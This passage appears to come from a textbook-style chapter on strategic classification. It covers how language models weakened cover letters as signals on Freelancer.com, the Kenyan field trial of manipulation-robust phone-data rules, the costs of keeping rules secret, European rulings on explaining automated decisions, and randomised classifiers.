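Costs can also change for reasons unrelated to the designer. Before language models, writing a cover letter for a particular job took time, so a tailored letter was some evidence of effort. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, measured how that evidence changed on Freelancer.com, an online marketplace for short jobs. They studied 2.7 million applications to about 61,000 coding jobs posted between January 2021 and July 2024.

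Each application contained a price and a short written proposal. Galdin and Silbert used a language model to score proposals from 0 to 18, mainly on how well they were tailored to the job. On a small sample, the model's scores matched a human reader's at least as closely as two human readers' scores matched each other. They measured effort as the time between a worker's first click on the job post and the application. The table compares applications from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 with applications to jobs posted after 26 March 2024.

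| | Before ChatGPT | From late March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per application | 1.47 minutes | 1.08 minutes |
| Average score | 5.16 | 7.50 |
| Value to employers of a score one standard deviation higher | $25.67 | $14.85 |
| Change in a hired worker's chance of a five-star completion, per point | +1.7 percentage points | none |

The third row shows how much less a worker would have to charge to have the same effect on hiring. Scores became more spread out, so the value of a single point fell even further, from about $9 to about $3. Among proposals written with the site's own AI tool, those that took longer had lower scores.

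A comparison over time can't separate the effect of language models from that of other changes, including a doubling of applications per job. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) provides a sharper test on the same platform. In April 2023, Freelancer.com introduced its writing tool without warning, and only for workers on certain membership plans. Cui and colleagues compared 5 million cover letters from workers with and without access and found that using the tool raised tailoring by 1.36 standard deviations.

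The tool helped write only 17% of letters after its launch, but the correlation between tailoring a letter and getting a reply fell by 51% across the market. Employers couldn't tell which letters came from the tool, so they had reason to doubt all of them. Some of the fall may be due to GPT-4, which OpenAI had released a month before the launch.

Tailored letters used to be informative partly because able workers found them easier to write, as in Spence's model. The tool reduced the effort of writing them and also weakened the link between ability and ease of writing. In Cui and colleagues' data, the best writers' letters improved 27% less than the weakest writers'. *Labor market signals* (2026) also finds that language models help weaker applicants most and make letters less informative. Letters could become more informative where able people gain more from the technology. The economist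 Bo Cowgill argues in *Does AI Cheapen Talk?* that generative AI can make skill easier to see under some conditions and harder under others.

Galdin and Silbert also estimated what would happen if written proposals carried no information. In their simulation, employers hired workers in the top fifth of ability 19% less often and those in the bottom fifth 14% more often. These figures come from a model fitted to data from before ChatGPT, so they are estimates of what losing that information alone would do, not measurements of the actual change in hiring.

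### People who don't respond as predicted

Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt (2021) argue in *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification* that real data often lack the gap below a cutoff and the spike at it that the standard model predicts. American lenders commonly used a credit score of 620 as a cutoff, yet scores in a 2003 dataset were spread smoothly on both sides. Restaurants had a reason to use fake reviews to push their Yelp ratings past the points where the site rounds up to the next half star, but earlier research found no significant jump at those points.

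New York's high school exit exams did show jumps at the pass marks, but teachers caused them by adjusting scores while grading. The jumps disappeared after the state reformed grading. Like the spike in Colombian poverty scores, they came from officials who could control the score precisely. People who have to change their own scores seem to be much less exact. The credit data are weaker evidence, since lenders used different cutoffs and considered other facts, but in all of these cases a designer could not have used a gap in the data to measure how far people can move their scores.

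Conclusions that assume everyone responds perfectly can also be fragile. On the exam with a reach of 10, every cutoff from 65 to 70 was a fixed point. But if one person in ten never games, the only people who show scores between 60 and 67 under a cutoff of 67 are these honest ones, and all of them are qualified. A school that retrains will therefore lower the cutoff to 60 to let them in. That attracts unqualified gamers, so the school starts raising the cutoff again. The cutoff reaches about 64.7 before dropping back to 60, and this cycle repeats forever. Jagadeesan and colleagues prove more generally that fixed points disappear when any positive share of people, chosen at random, don't respond.

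Their third objection is that the standard model leads to unnecessarily harsh rules. It assumes that everyone will game the classifier until the effort outweighs the benefit of being accepted, so the designer sets the threshold at that point. No other model in a broad class, where nobody puts in more effort than acceptance is worth, leads to a rule that burdens qualified people more.

Jagadeesan and colleagues propose a noisy-response model, in which each person responds as well as possible to a slightly wrong version of the rule. Suppose half of the exam takers think the cutoff is 5 points higher than it is, and half think it is 5 points lower. If the cutoff is 70, all qualified people between 60 and 65 fail, because those who expect 75 give up and those who expect 65 stop at 65. Half of the people between 65 and 70 also fail, because they think their scores are already high enough. In total,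 the school gets 7.5% of decisions wrong, whereas any cutoff from 60 to 65 would get only 2.5% wrong.

With noisy responses, the data change smoothly as the rule changes, which restores the fixed points. Jagadeesan and colleagues suggest that a designer could estimate the noise and the costs from information about individuals, without first deploying a classifier. This would avoid using real decisions to experiment on applicants, but the designer would have to measure the amount of noise and would still need the cost function.

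Random noise may also be too simple a description of people's mistakes. *Beyond Rational Illusion* (Lv, Mao and colleagues, 2026) uses prospect theory, a psychological account of how people make risky choices. In its model, people give losses more weight than gains, judge outcomes against a personal reference point and overestimate small chances. If people on the exam felt each unit of cost as 2.25 units, the paper's value for loss aversion, their reach would fall from 10 to 4.4, and a cutoff of 70 would wrongly reject 5.6% of applicants.

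Lv and colleagues used six datasets to compare a classifier built on this model with a standard one built on the assumption that people respond rationally. The standard classifier was 5.5 to 8.4 percentage points less accurate when simulated people had psychological biases than when they behaved rationally. In the biased case, the new classifier was 9 to 13 points more accurate than the standard one. These gains are probably larger than a real designer would see, because the method was built to handle the kind of biases that were simulated. To fit the model to real people, the designer would need examples of their features before and after manipulation.

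Ebrahimi and colleagues show that a classifier can make more errors when people game it badly than when everyone games it perfectly. This happens if qualified people underestimate what they need to do while unqualified people overshoot.

### When a rough estimate is enough

However, a designer who ignores gaming is also guessing about costs. She assumes that nobody can change anything, which is usually a bad guess. On the exam with a true reach of 10, any estimate above 0 and below 20 gives a better cutoff than ignoring gaming. A school that guessed 6 or 14 would get 4% of decisions wrong instead of 10%. The spam classifier that Hardt and colleagues tested also outperformed a standard one when its assumed costs were moderately wrong.

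The designer may not need the whole cost matrix. If she has already chosen the weights and everyone has the same costs, she only needs to know how far people can raise the weighted total. The other numbers matter only for choosing the best weights. She also doesn't have to separate real costs from psychology, because a cutoff depends only on how far people can raise their totals, and that may be the same for someone who finds tricks expensive and someone who just hates spending money on them.

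These arguments are strongest for a rule with a few features, stable costs and people spread widely around the cutoff. They are weaker for a rule with hundreds of features, because badly underestimating the cost of one route to a higher score can undo the correction. They also don't help much when a new technology changes the costs, as it did with cover letters. Even a careful measurement of the cost of a tailored letter in 2021 would have been wrong two years later.

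A classifier that leaves out features that are easy to change can be designed with less information about manipulation costs. In the example where two features have manipulation costs of 1 and 0.1 per unit, dropping the second reduces people's reach from about 10 to 1 and removes nearly all the uncertainty about it, but the classifier loses whatever that feature would have predicted. Employers on Freelancer.com made a similar change when they started to rely more on workers' past reviews, which Cui and colleagues warn may favour established workers over newcomers. Reviews are also a poor replacement for proposals, as Galdin and Silbert estimate that reputation and the other visible facts about workers explain only about 3% of the differences in ability that proposals used to reveal.

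## A field test: phone data and rewards in Kenya

Björkegren and colleagues measured manipulation costs by paying people in Nairobi to change how they used their phones. They built strategy-robust rules from the results, deployed them alongside standard rules, and compared the accuracy of the two. They know of no earlier test of this kind on real people with money at stake.

Björkegren and Blumenstock (2019) registered the trial as *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, and Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020) used the same title for their working paper. The paper's title changed to *Training Machine Learning to Anticipate Manipulation* in 2023 and *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* by 2025. "Robust" is more accurate than "proof" because participants could still earn more by gaming these rules.

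The experiment imitated digital credit, in which a lender uses data from an applicant's phone to decide on a small loan. In 2018, 27% of Kenyan adults had such a loan outstanding. Some borrowers had already learned to game the lenders. In one case from 2015, a fraudster used 30 SIM cards to study a lender's decisions for several months, then took $30,000 in a day and disappeared. Financial regulations prevented the researchers from making loans, so they paid rewards instead. The average weekly payout was similar in size to a typical digital loan in Kenya at the time, about $4.80.

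### The app and the random payments

The 1,557 participants were adults who owned a smartphone and could travel to a research centre in Nairobi. They installed an app that recorded when they called and texted, which apps they used, when they charged the battery and so on, which gave more than 1,000 features. Each week they could accept a new offer through the app, and the researchers paid them by mobile money. One Kenyan shilling was worth about one US cent. The offers came in three forms:

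1. In control weeks, participants received a fixed sum however they used their phones. These weeks showed their natural behaviour.
2. In other weeks, the app paid for one randomly chosen behaviour at a random rate, such as 3 shillings for each text sent in the evening. A few rates were negative, so that participants lost money each time they did something.
3. In the last eight weeks, the reward depended on a prediction about the participant. One offer promised up to 1,000 shillings if the app guessed that the person was a high earner.

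The rates in the second group were random, so people on high rates did not otherwise differ systematically from people on low ones. Any difference in their behaviour could therefore be attributed to the payments.

As in Frankel and Kartik's model, the cost of changing a behaviour grows with the square of the change. Someone with average gaming ability who earns $\beta$ cents per action therefore changes a behaviour by $\beta/c$ actions, where $c$ is the cost parameter for that behaviour. The researchers could then estimate $c$ from how strongly people responded to different rates. The table gives some of their estimates and the weekly change each implies at one cent per action.

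| Behaviour | Estimated cost $c$ | Change for one cent each |
|---|---|---|
| Texts sent | 0.035 | 29 |
| Texts received | 0.037 | 27 |
| Calls made | 0.48 | 2.1 |
| Calls received | 1.11 | 0.9 |
| Different people who text you | 6.04 | 0.17 |
| Average length of evening calls, in seconds | 19,761 | 0.00005 |

Texts were easier to manipulate than calls, and outgoing calls were easier to manipulate than incoming ones. Complicated measures, such as how much a person's texting varied from day to day, were harder to change than simple counts.

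In the August 2026 appendix by Björkegren and colleagues, cost estimates for the 64 behaviours range from 0.03 for texts sent to 184 billion for the share of time spent near the research centre. The highest estimates are unrealistic because the experiment detected almost no response for those behaviours, and the estimation method deliberately pushes costs upwards when the evidence of a response is weak. Some of the low estimates are uncertain too. A direct regression estimated that each extra cent per text led people to send 24.5 more texts a week, with a standard error of 16.1. The evidence that people responded to the payments is much stronger for all the behaviours together than for any one of them.

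People also differed in how easily they could change their behaviour. Someone at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found it twice as easy as someone at the 10th. Self-reported technical skill explained little of this, since people who rated their skills as advanced found manipulation only about 9% easier. The differences were largest for behaviours that were easy to change on average, whereas those that were hard to change tended to be hard for everyone.

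### From costs to a rule

Each rule was meant to pay people according to a characteristic, such as income, that the researchers knew from a survey but the rule could not use directly. The researchers converted each characteristic into a target reward between 0 and 1,000 shillings. For example, someone at or above the 90th percentile of income had a target of 1,000. Each rule paid a constant plus a set amount for each call, text or other behaviour.

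The strategy-robust estimator works in four steps:

1. Estimate each person's natural behaviour by averaging over their control weeks.
2. Estimate the cost of each behaviour from the random payments, allowing for differences by technical skill.
3. Estimate how gaming ability varies for other reasons, by checking who changed their behaviour more or less than the costs predict.
4. Search for the rule whose payments would be closest to the targets after everyone had responded to it.

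Let $x_{ik}$ be how much person $i$ naturally does of behaviour $k$, $g_i$ their gaming ability, and $T_i$ their target reward. If the rule pays a constant $\beta_0$ and $\beta_k$ for each unit of behaviour $k$, the fourth step minimises the average over people of

$$\Big(T_i-\beta_0-\sum_k \beta_k\Big(x_{ik}+\frac{g_i\beta_k}{c_k}\Big)\Big)^2$$

The designer doesn't know each person's $g_i$, so the method repeats the calculation with random draws from the estimated distribution of $g_i$ and averages the results. It also adds a LASSO penalty on large weights. The researchers set this penalty so that each rule had at most three features, because they wanted participants to be able to read the rules on cheap phones with small screens. For the standard rules, they used the same penalty but assumed that people would keep to their natural behaviour.

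In this model, gaming raises a person's reward by $g_i\sum_k \beta_k^2/c_k$. As in Frankel and Kartik's theory, only differences in gaming ability cause errors. Large weights do the most harm on features with low manipulation costs. Doubling a feature's weight quadruples what people can gain from manipulating it, and cutting its cost to a tenth multiplies the gain by ten.

The rules that Björkegren and colleagues used to predict income illustrate the adjustment:

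| Cents paid for each | Standard rule | Strategy-robust rule |
|---|---|---|
| Text sent | −0.395 | −0.107 |
| Text received | 0.065 | 0 |
| Text sent or received in the evening | 0 | −0.121 |
| Call made | 0.625 | 0.542 |

High earners naturally made more calls and sent fewer texts. The robust rule keeps most of the weight on calls, which are fairly hard to change, and removes almost three-quarters of the weight on texts sent. It also replaces texts received with evening texts, which are slightly harder to manipulate.

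With these weights and costs, gaming would raise a typical participant's reward by about 5.4 cents a week under the standard rule and 1.2 cents under the robust one. Both are tiny compared with the average payout of more than $3. People who were unusually good at gaming could gain more, but the income rule gave participants little incentive to game it.

### What happened when people saw the rules

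In the final eight weeks, from November 2019 to January 2020, the researchers randomly assigned participants a characteristic for the app to predict, a standard or robust rule, and a hidden or disclosed version of that rule. With a hidden rule, people knew only which characteristic the app predicted. With a disclosed rule, they also saw the payment formula in plain language. One message offered 200 shillings, minus 1 for every 10 texts sent, minus 1 for every 10 evening texts, plus 5 for every 10 calls made. An on-screen calculator with sliders showed what different amounts of phone use would earn.

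People who saw the formula were much better at responding to it. Across all the rules, 75% of the estimated changes in behaviour were in the direction that paid more when the rule was shown, compared with 39% when it was hidden. Most of the individual estimates were too imprecise to distinguish from chance. For the standard income rule, showing people the formula was associated with about 14 more calls and 17 fewer texts a week. Both changes were in the direction that paid more, but neither was statistically significant.

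The researchers measured accuracy by root mean squared error, roughly the typical gap between the reward a person received and their target. The table pools eight characteristics: income, intelligence, marital status, technical skill, general phone activity, number of people contacted, texts sent and texts received.

| Error, all characteristics | Standard rule | Strategy-robust rule |
|---|---|---|
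| Control weeks, nobody games | $3.66 | $3.74 |
| Rule deployed but hidden | $3.78 | $3.71 |
| Rule deployed and disclosed | $4.64 | $4.13 |
| Model's prediction for disclosure | $7.78 | $4.02 |

With disclosure, the robust rules' error was $0.51 (11%) lower. If the two methods were equally accurate, a gap this large would arise by chance about 2% of the time (p = 0.021). The robust rules also paid out less, averaging $3.54 compared with $3.96.

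In the control weeks, when nobody had a reason to game the rules, the robust rules were only about 2% less accurate than the standard ones. When the rules were deployed in secret, the robust ones had $0.07 less error, although this difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.089).

The results for income alone were inconclusive. With disclosure, the robust rule's error was $0.19 lower than the standard rule's, but the difference was far from significant (p = 0.495). This comparison had only 90 weekly observations under the standard rule and 74 under the robust one, while the pooled comparison had more than 1,200 under each method. The evidence therefore supports the method on average across these characteristics, but not for income in particular.

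#### The cost of disclosure

Disclosing the standard rules raised their error from $3.78 to $4.64, or 23%. Switching to a robust rule and disclosing it would raise the error from $3.78 to $4.13, or 9.3%. The robust rule thus removed 59% of the error that disclosure added. In 2020, Björkegren and colleagues had estimated the increase with a robust rule at about 8%.

The 9.3% figure is an estimate of how much accuracy an organisation would lose by moving from a secret standard rule to a public robust one. Disclosure alone raised the robust rules' error by 11%, from $3.71 when they were hidden. The 9.3% estimate has a standard error of 4.2 percentage points, so a loss of 1% or 17% would also be compatible with the data.

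The researchers could have predicted this loss quite well without disclosing anything. Using only the control weeks and the random payments, their model implied a loss of 9.8% from moving to disclosed robust rules. Such a forecast would be valuable to an organisation under pressure to explain its decisions, because it can't take back a formula after disclosing it.

### Cheaper ways to resist gaming

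Most organisations would hesitate to spend 19 weeks paying people to change their behaviour before deploying a rule. Björkegren and colleagues looked at several ways to reduce the cost.

One is to observe each person only once, as a lender might with a loan applicant. The researchers simulated this by randomly picking one incentivised week per person and re-estimating the costs, many times over. The estimates averaged across these draws had a correlation of 0.9987 with the originals. Single observations therefore don't distort the estimates much on average, but the estimates from any one such dataset can be noisy. The estimated effect of technical skill, for example, varied widely from draw to draw.

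A second approach is to ask people to predict the effect of payment. The researchers told 13 experts in relevant fields and 158 online workers how much of an activity a typical Kenyan did in a week, then asked how much that person would do if paid for it. The online workers earned a bonus for predictions within 25% of the truth, and the most accurate expert won $50. Even so, the costs implied by the predictions had a correlation of only 0.30 with the measured costs.

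The guesses differed little between behaviours that were easy to change and those that were hard. Among the seven behaviours used in the final income and intelligence rules, the highest guessed cost was about one and a half times the lowest, while the highest measured cost was about a hundred times the lowest. One respondent thought people could easily exploit some of the offers for hundreds of dollars by phoning a friend and leaving the line open all day.

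The third approach drops the features that are easiest to manipulate and trains a standard rule on the rest, with no cost terms in the formula. The researchers tried this twice, first keeping the half of the behaviours that were hardest to manipulate and then only the hardest quarter. The next table compares the errors their model predicts for each rule if it were disclosed. They refitted all the rules after the experiment and did not deploy the alternatives, so none of these figures is a field result.

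| Predicted error with disclosure | Income | Intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Standard rule, all features | $3.876 | $4.988 |
| Robust rule, guessed costs | $3.644 | $4.989 |
| Standard rule, harder half of features | $3.602 | $4.991 |
| Standard rule, hardest quarter of features | $3.615 | $4.999 |
| Robust rule, measured costs | $3.591 | $4.975 |

For income, the cheaper methods come surprisingly close to the one that uses measured costs. Guessed costs deliver about four-fifths of its predicted improvement, and dropping the half of the features that are easier to manipulate delivers 96%. The guesses helped by reducing the penalty for each text sent from 0.50 cents to 0.33 cents, while measured costs reduced it to 0.10 cents.

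Neither shortcut helps with intelligence. The target was $10 for people who scored above the median on a test of non-verbal reasoning and nothing for the others, so paying everyone $5 would produce an error of exactly $5. A standard rule limited to the quarter of features that are hardest to change does practically no better, because the useful information is in features that people can change.

Dropping features has two further drawbacks. The designer still needs to know which features are easy to manipulate, and the survey suggests that people are not very good at guessing. The features that remain can also be hard to explain. A rule based on how much someone's evening texting varies from day to day may resist gaming partly because people don't know how to change that variation, which makes disclosing the rule less useful to them.

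### How far the results apply elsewhere

The experiment is the best evidence so far that a strategy-robust rule can work outside a simulation, but its conditions were mild. Each offer lasted a week, so participants had little time to experiment, share tricks or look for help, and no business emerged to sell them that help. Gaming of a permanent public rule might get worse over the years. The participants were also volunteers who might send a few extra texts, a different kind of opponent from the fraudster with 30 SIM cards.

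Participants didn't have to repay the rewards, which rose gradually with each rewarded action. A lender that accepts or rejects applicants creates a different incentive, because a small change can get someone just below the cutoff a whole loan but gets someone far below it nothing. The Kenyan rules are closer to Frankel and Kartik's scholarships of varying size than to the exam with a cutoff, so the trial doesn't directly show how well a robust cutoff would work.

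The phone data were also weak predictors. In Björkegren and colleagues' regressions, ten features together explained less than 3% of the variation in income or intelligence. They attribute this to a small, fairly uniform sample observed for a short time. With such weak predictors, a good rule can't pay much for any behaviour, so people have little to gain by changing it. Better data would justify larger weights, which would give people more reason to game the rule and leave the designer with more accuracy to protect.

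Limiting each rule to three features avoided much of the difficulty of measuring costs. The researchers also set all interactions between behaviours to zero. Interactions can matter in principle. For example, paying people for missed incoming calls led them to send more texts, perhaps to ask their friends to ring. But about 95% of the estimated interactions were not statistically significant, even in an experiment of this size. Ignoring interactions would be riskier for a lender using hundreds of features.

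#### Choices made along the way

The pooled result depends on which characteristics the researchers chose to predict. One criterion was that the standard and robust rules differ enough to make a comparison worthwhile. Björkegren and colleagues acknowledge that this tends to select cases that are especially sensitive to manipulation. Four of the eight characteristics were measures of phone use. A rule designed to identify people who naturally send many texts will probably pay for texts, which are the easiest thing to fake. The 11% improvement is therefore probably larger than a designer would get with a typical prediction problem.

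That criterion was not in the plan the researchers had registered before the comparison began. They also departed from that plan when a larger budget let them raise the maximum reward from 250 to 1,000 shillings, recruit more people and add four weeks. Server problems prevented some participants from uploading data in the first two weeks of the comparison, and the researchers excluded a whole week because of a later blackout. They dropped one characteristic, age, because a formatting change had wiped out about 90% of the birth years.

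The researchers also found two mistakes in their method. Until the last week, their code handled variation in gaming ability incorrectly, and their search for the best cost estimates had stopped too early. According to the corrected model, the typical robust rule they deployed still achieved 90% of the available improvement. The mistakes would normally make the robust rules perform worse, so they are unlikely to explain the rules' success. The choice of characteristics is a more serious reason for caution.

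Another possible problem is that some people took part in both the cost measurements and the final test. To check whether this affected the result, the researchers excluded anyone they had previously paid for a behaviour used in the rule being tested. With disclosure, the errors were then $4.68 for the standard rules and $4.11 for the robust ones, a slightly larger advantage than before the exclusions.

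#### A model that expected too much gaming

The model greatly overestimated how much disclosure would increase the standard rules' error. Using the corrected cost estimates, it predicted a rise to $7.78, more than double the figure for the control weeks, but the actual error was $4.64. Its prediction using the preliminary estimates, $5.83, was closer.

There are several possible reasons. Participants responded less to negative rates than the model assumes, and the standard income rule, for example, relied heavily on a penalty for texts. Rewards also stopped at 1,000 shillings, so someone who had reached the maximum gained nothing by doing more. And many people may not have bothered to earn a few extra cents.

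These forecasts depended heavily on a setting for how much gaming ability varies. The researchers first chose a value high enough to make the robust rules differ from the standard ones in simulations. They then checked how well the model matched people's behaviour and kept that value in all but one week. When they later set the variation close to zero, the model ranked the disclosed rules by accuracy about as poorly as a model that ignored gaming. Setting the variation too high also made the rankings worse. A designer with no data from a deployed rule would have to guess this setting, which largely determines how cautious the robust rule is.

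The model was much better at comparing rules than at predicting how much damage gaming would do. With the final setting, it ranked the disclosed rules almost as well as the ordinary method ranked hidden ones. Björkegren and colleagues conclude that precise estimates of manipulation costs may not be essential, as long as a designer can identify and avoid rules that are easy to exploit. The deployed rules support this, since they worked even though they were based on flawed estimates. But a designer who used the same model to decide whether gaming was serious enough to justify a robust rule would have overestimated the benefit, because the model predicted an improvement of $3.76, about seven times what the experiment found.

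## Secrecy and randomness as defences

Björkegren and colleagues designed their robust rules to stay accurate when disclosed. Many organisations keep their formulas secret instead, and the Kenyan trial suggests why, since disclosure raised the standard rules' error by 23%. The argument for secrecy has three premises: people can't game a rule they don't know, they won't discover the rule, and their wrong guesses do no harm.

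People need to see a rule to exploit its details, since few would guess that an app rewards calls and penalises texts. But they can often guess roughly what a rule rewards, as applicants did when they withheld low test scores or described themselves to an AI as more analytical.

Secret rules also tend to become known. Hardt and colleagues warned in their original paper that information about a classifier may leak and that outsiders can often infer how it works from its decisions. In Germany, the OpenSCHUFA project collected data from volunteers to try to reverse-engineer the credit bureau SCHUFA's secret scoring method. Simple rules are especially easy to learn. On the exam, someone who hears the scores and results of 100 random applicants will usually know the cutoff to within a couple of points.

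### The price of opacity

A guess that is almost right can do more damage than no guess at all. Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, study a firm that uses a strategy-robust rule, keeps it secret, and hopes that people will respond much as if they knew it. People look at examples of other applicants' features and results, infer a rule from them, and respond to that. If $f$ is the real rule and $\hat f$ is the one people believe in, the price of opacity is

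$$\mathrm{err}(f,\hat f)-\mathrm{err}(f,f)$$

The first term is the error rate of $f$ when people respond to $\hat f$, and the second is its error rate when they respond to $f$. If the first is larger, the firm would make fewer mistakes by disclosing the rule.

In the exam with a cutoff of 70 and a reach of 10, disclosure leads to no errors. If everyone believes that the cutoff is 71, qualified people with natural scores between 60 and 61 give up, and the school gets 1% of decisions wrong. If everyone believes that it is 69, those between 60 and 69 raise their scores only to 69, those between 69 and 70 do nothing, and all of them fail. The error rate is then 10%, although the real and imagined rules give different results for only 1% of natural scores.

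Ghalme and colleagues prove that whenever a wrong belief changes somebody's result, that person would have got in under disclosure and now fails. Secrecy can therefore correct a mistake only by keeping out an unqualified person whom the disclosed rule would have admitted. The share of such people can't exceed the disclosed rule's error rate. If $E$ is the set of people whose results change, the price of opacity must be positive when

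$$\Pr(E) > 2\,\mathrm{err}(f,f)$$

Secrecy can also reduce errors. If the school uses the naive cutoff of 60 and everyone believes it is 59, the unqualified gamers all stop short of 60, and the error rate falls from 10% to zero. Secrecy helps here because the people who need to game the rule are the ones the school wants to keep out.

In their first experiment, Ghalme and colleagues simulated people with one normally distributed feature. The robust cutoff was so high that nearly half the population was qualified but could pass only by gaming the rule. When people saw only a few examples, secrecy added about 50 percentage points to the error rate. This increase levelled off at about 30 points once they saw 100 or so. Their guesses were by then very accurate, but anyone who stopped just short of the cutoff still failed.

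The second experiment used 20,222 loan applications to Prosper, a peer-to-peer lending site, with the site's own risk scores as labels. Secrecy added about 9 percentage points of error when borrowers saw few examples and about 4 points when they saw 4,096. With few examples, about half of the qualified borrowers did not get loans they would have got under a disclosed rule. Ghalme and colleagues also used the site's social network to follow individual borrowers who learned only from their contacts. One would have got a loan if she had changed nothing. But because the lender had rejected all but one of her contacts, she made changes that led it to reject her as well.

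The experiments used real applications but simulated the borrowers' responses, and the main experiments assumed that borrowers trust their guesses completely. People who know they are guessing would probably aim higher. In the exam example, if those who believe the cutoff is 69 aim for 72 when they can, the error rate falls from 10% to at most 2%.

The price of opacity also compares publishing a robust rule with hiding that same rule. If secrecy stopped people from gaming, the school could use a secret cutoff of 60, make no errors, and save everyone the crammer's fees. In Kenya, even the robust rules were more accurate when hidden. Ghalme and colleagues' result is mainly a warning against raising a cutoff to allow for gaming and then hiding it from the qualified people who have to reach it.

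### Hiding a rule that keeps changing

An organisation might try to stay ahead of gamers by updating its secret rule often. Shao, Xie and Yang (2025), in *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?*, consider people who can't see the current rule but know the earlier ones, like applicants to universities that publish past cutoffs. These people respond to a weighted average of past rules, in which each round counts $\gamma$ times as much as the round after it.

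Suppose a college has accepted one certificate for many years and then switches to another. Applicants have time to earn only one of them, and only qualified applicants can earn the new one. The new rule needs seven rounds to outweigh the old one in the average if $\gamma$ is 0.9, and 69 rounds if $\gamma$ is 0.99. Until then, qualified applicants keep earning the old certificate. If the college had announced the change, they would have switched at once.

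Shao and colleagues prove that in some cases secrecy multiplies the number of mistakes by roughly $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 10 when $\gamma$ is 0.9. In other cases, it multiplies them by the number of kinds of people who can pass as the same kind. This happens because secrecy also hides information from the designer. People who know they can't get accepted leave their features alone, so if rejecting them was a mistake, she can learn from it. But people who have to guess may change their features anyway, and then she can't tell what their original features were.

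These are worst cases in which the designer never randomises and some fixed rule would have avoided all mistakes. How often secrecy backfires like this in practice is an open question.

### What European law requires organisations to explain

Complete secrecy may also be illegal. Article 15 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people subject to certain automated decisions a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Article 22 restricts these decisions, which *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) describes as those made by technical means without meaningful human involvement.

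In the leading case, *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien*, an Austrian mobile operator refused a customer a phone contract worth ten euros a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, and she asked how the firm had reached it (SmarterArticles, *The Hollow Explanation*, 2026). The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in February 2025 that such a firm must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. Neither handing over the algorithm nor describing every step of the calculation is enough. In its press release, the court added that it could be appropriate to tell people how far different data would have changed the result.

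Germany's Federal Court of Justice took up the question in four cases against SCHUFA. *Der Ineffektivitätsgrundsatz in der deutschen Schufa-Rechtsprechung* (Janal, 2026) described the cases before the court ruled in October 2026. The court rejected SCHUFA's blanket claim of trade secrecy and held that the company must explain how it weighs each type of data (Rijo, 2026, *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court*). A court in Dresden must now rehear the cases. SCHUFA is already rebuilding the model in dispute, but *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut* (Hubrig, 2026) argues that the rulings still matter because they set a dangerous course.

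These rulings don't require a firm to publish its formula, but the explanations they do require can help people game it. In the exam example, telling one rejected applicant that 70 would have been enough reveals the entire rule to anyone who hears about it. Explaining a score based on hundreds of features reveals much less, although people can pool what they learn.

### How randomness reduces the gain from gaming

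A designer who has to disclose her rule can still reduce the incentive to game it by making decisions partly at random, as in the truthful exam rule. Gaming then only raises the chance of acceptance, which may not be enough to make it worthwhile.

Braverman and Garg (2020), in *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification*, give a small example. Half of the population is qualified and has a natural score of 2. The other half is unqualified and has a natural score of 1. Acceptance is worth 1, and raising a score from 1 to 2 costs 0.5. If the designer accepts only people who show a 2, everyone will show a 2. She can't raise the cutoff because 2 is the highest possible score, so every rule that doesn't use chance gets half of its decisions wrong.

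Now suppose she accepts everyone with a 2 and flips a coin for everyone with a 1. Raising a score from 1 to 2 increases the chance of acceptance by one half, which only equals the cost of raising it, so nobody does. Her only mistakes are accepting the unqualified people who win the coin toss. They make up a quarter of the population, so accuracy rises from 50% to 75%.

If moving up costs $c$ instead, she has to accept a share $1-c$ of the people with a 1, and the error rate is $(1-c)/2$. This is 5% when $c$ is 0.9 and 45% when it is 0.1. Randomness helps a lot when the cost is slightly too low to deter people by itself, but it achieves little when the cost is close to zero.

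Braverman and Garg also define a rule's efficiency as its accuracy minus the cost of gaming to qualified people, averaged over the population. For a single feature and under mild conditions on costs, they prove that no rule is more efficient than the best rule that nobody games. The proof takes any rule and constructs a new one, which gives each person the chance of acceptance they would have obtained by gaming the original, minus the cost of doing so. Under the new rule, any drop in a qualified person's chance of acceptance is no larger than the gaming cost they save, and unqualified people are accepted no more often than before.

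On the exam, the cutoff of 70 makes no mistakes, but spending by qualified people averages 0.05 across the whole population, so its efficiency is 95%. The truthful rule has an efficiency of 97.5%. A designer who cares only about accuracy would still prefer the cutoff, and the theorem can fail if spending counts for less than accuracy.

### When gaming is free

Sundaram and colleagues show that, when people are judged on several features, a random choice among linear classifiers can sort a population perfectly after gaming even where no single linear classifier can. This requires gaming to have a cost. If people can change their features freely within some limit, and a random choice among several classifiers makes no mistakes, then each of those classifiers would also make none on its own. If everyone wants to be accepted, this is because every qualified person must be able to reach feature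 values that all the classifiers accept, and no unqualified person can reach values that any of them accepts.

When errors are unavoidable, randomising over linear classifiers can help even if gaming is free, but only because the designer has limited herself to linear classifiers. With free moves, everyone goes to the reachable value with the highest chance of acceptance. The designer could instead pick a threshold and always accept every value whose chance of acceptance under randomisation meets it. Averaged over all thresholds, this is as accurate as randomising, so at least one fixed threshold must be at least as accurate.

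Randomness can also help a designer learn. *On Randomized Algorithms in Online Strategic Classification* (Hutton, Melrod and Shao, 2026) studies people who arrive one at a time, each with a limited number of free moves. The designer draws a rule at random for each person. She does better to reveal that rule than only the odds of each rule, because uncertainty deters nobody when moves are free. If she reveals only the odds, her mistakes beyond those of the best fixed rule can grow in proportion to the number of people.

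One randomised method occasionally accepts everyone. Nobody then has a reason to game the rule, so the designer sees people's natural features and can eliminate candidate rules that would have made a mistake. When a perfect rule exists, however, randomising helps only temporarily. For a simple family of rules and 100 available moves per person, the advantage lasts for roughly the first 10,000 people, after which the worst case is about as bad as without randomness.

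When no rule is perfect, Hutton and colleagues' method learns at the same rate as is possible without gaming. For a million people and 1,000 candidate rules, their bound is about 2,600 more mistakes than the best fixed rule would make, ignoring constant factors. The best earlier bound, also ignoring constants, is about 67,000. The method assumes that the designer knows which moves are possible.

### Tests that people can falsify

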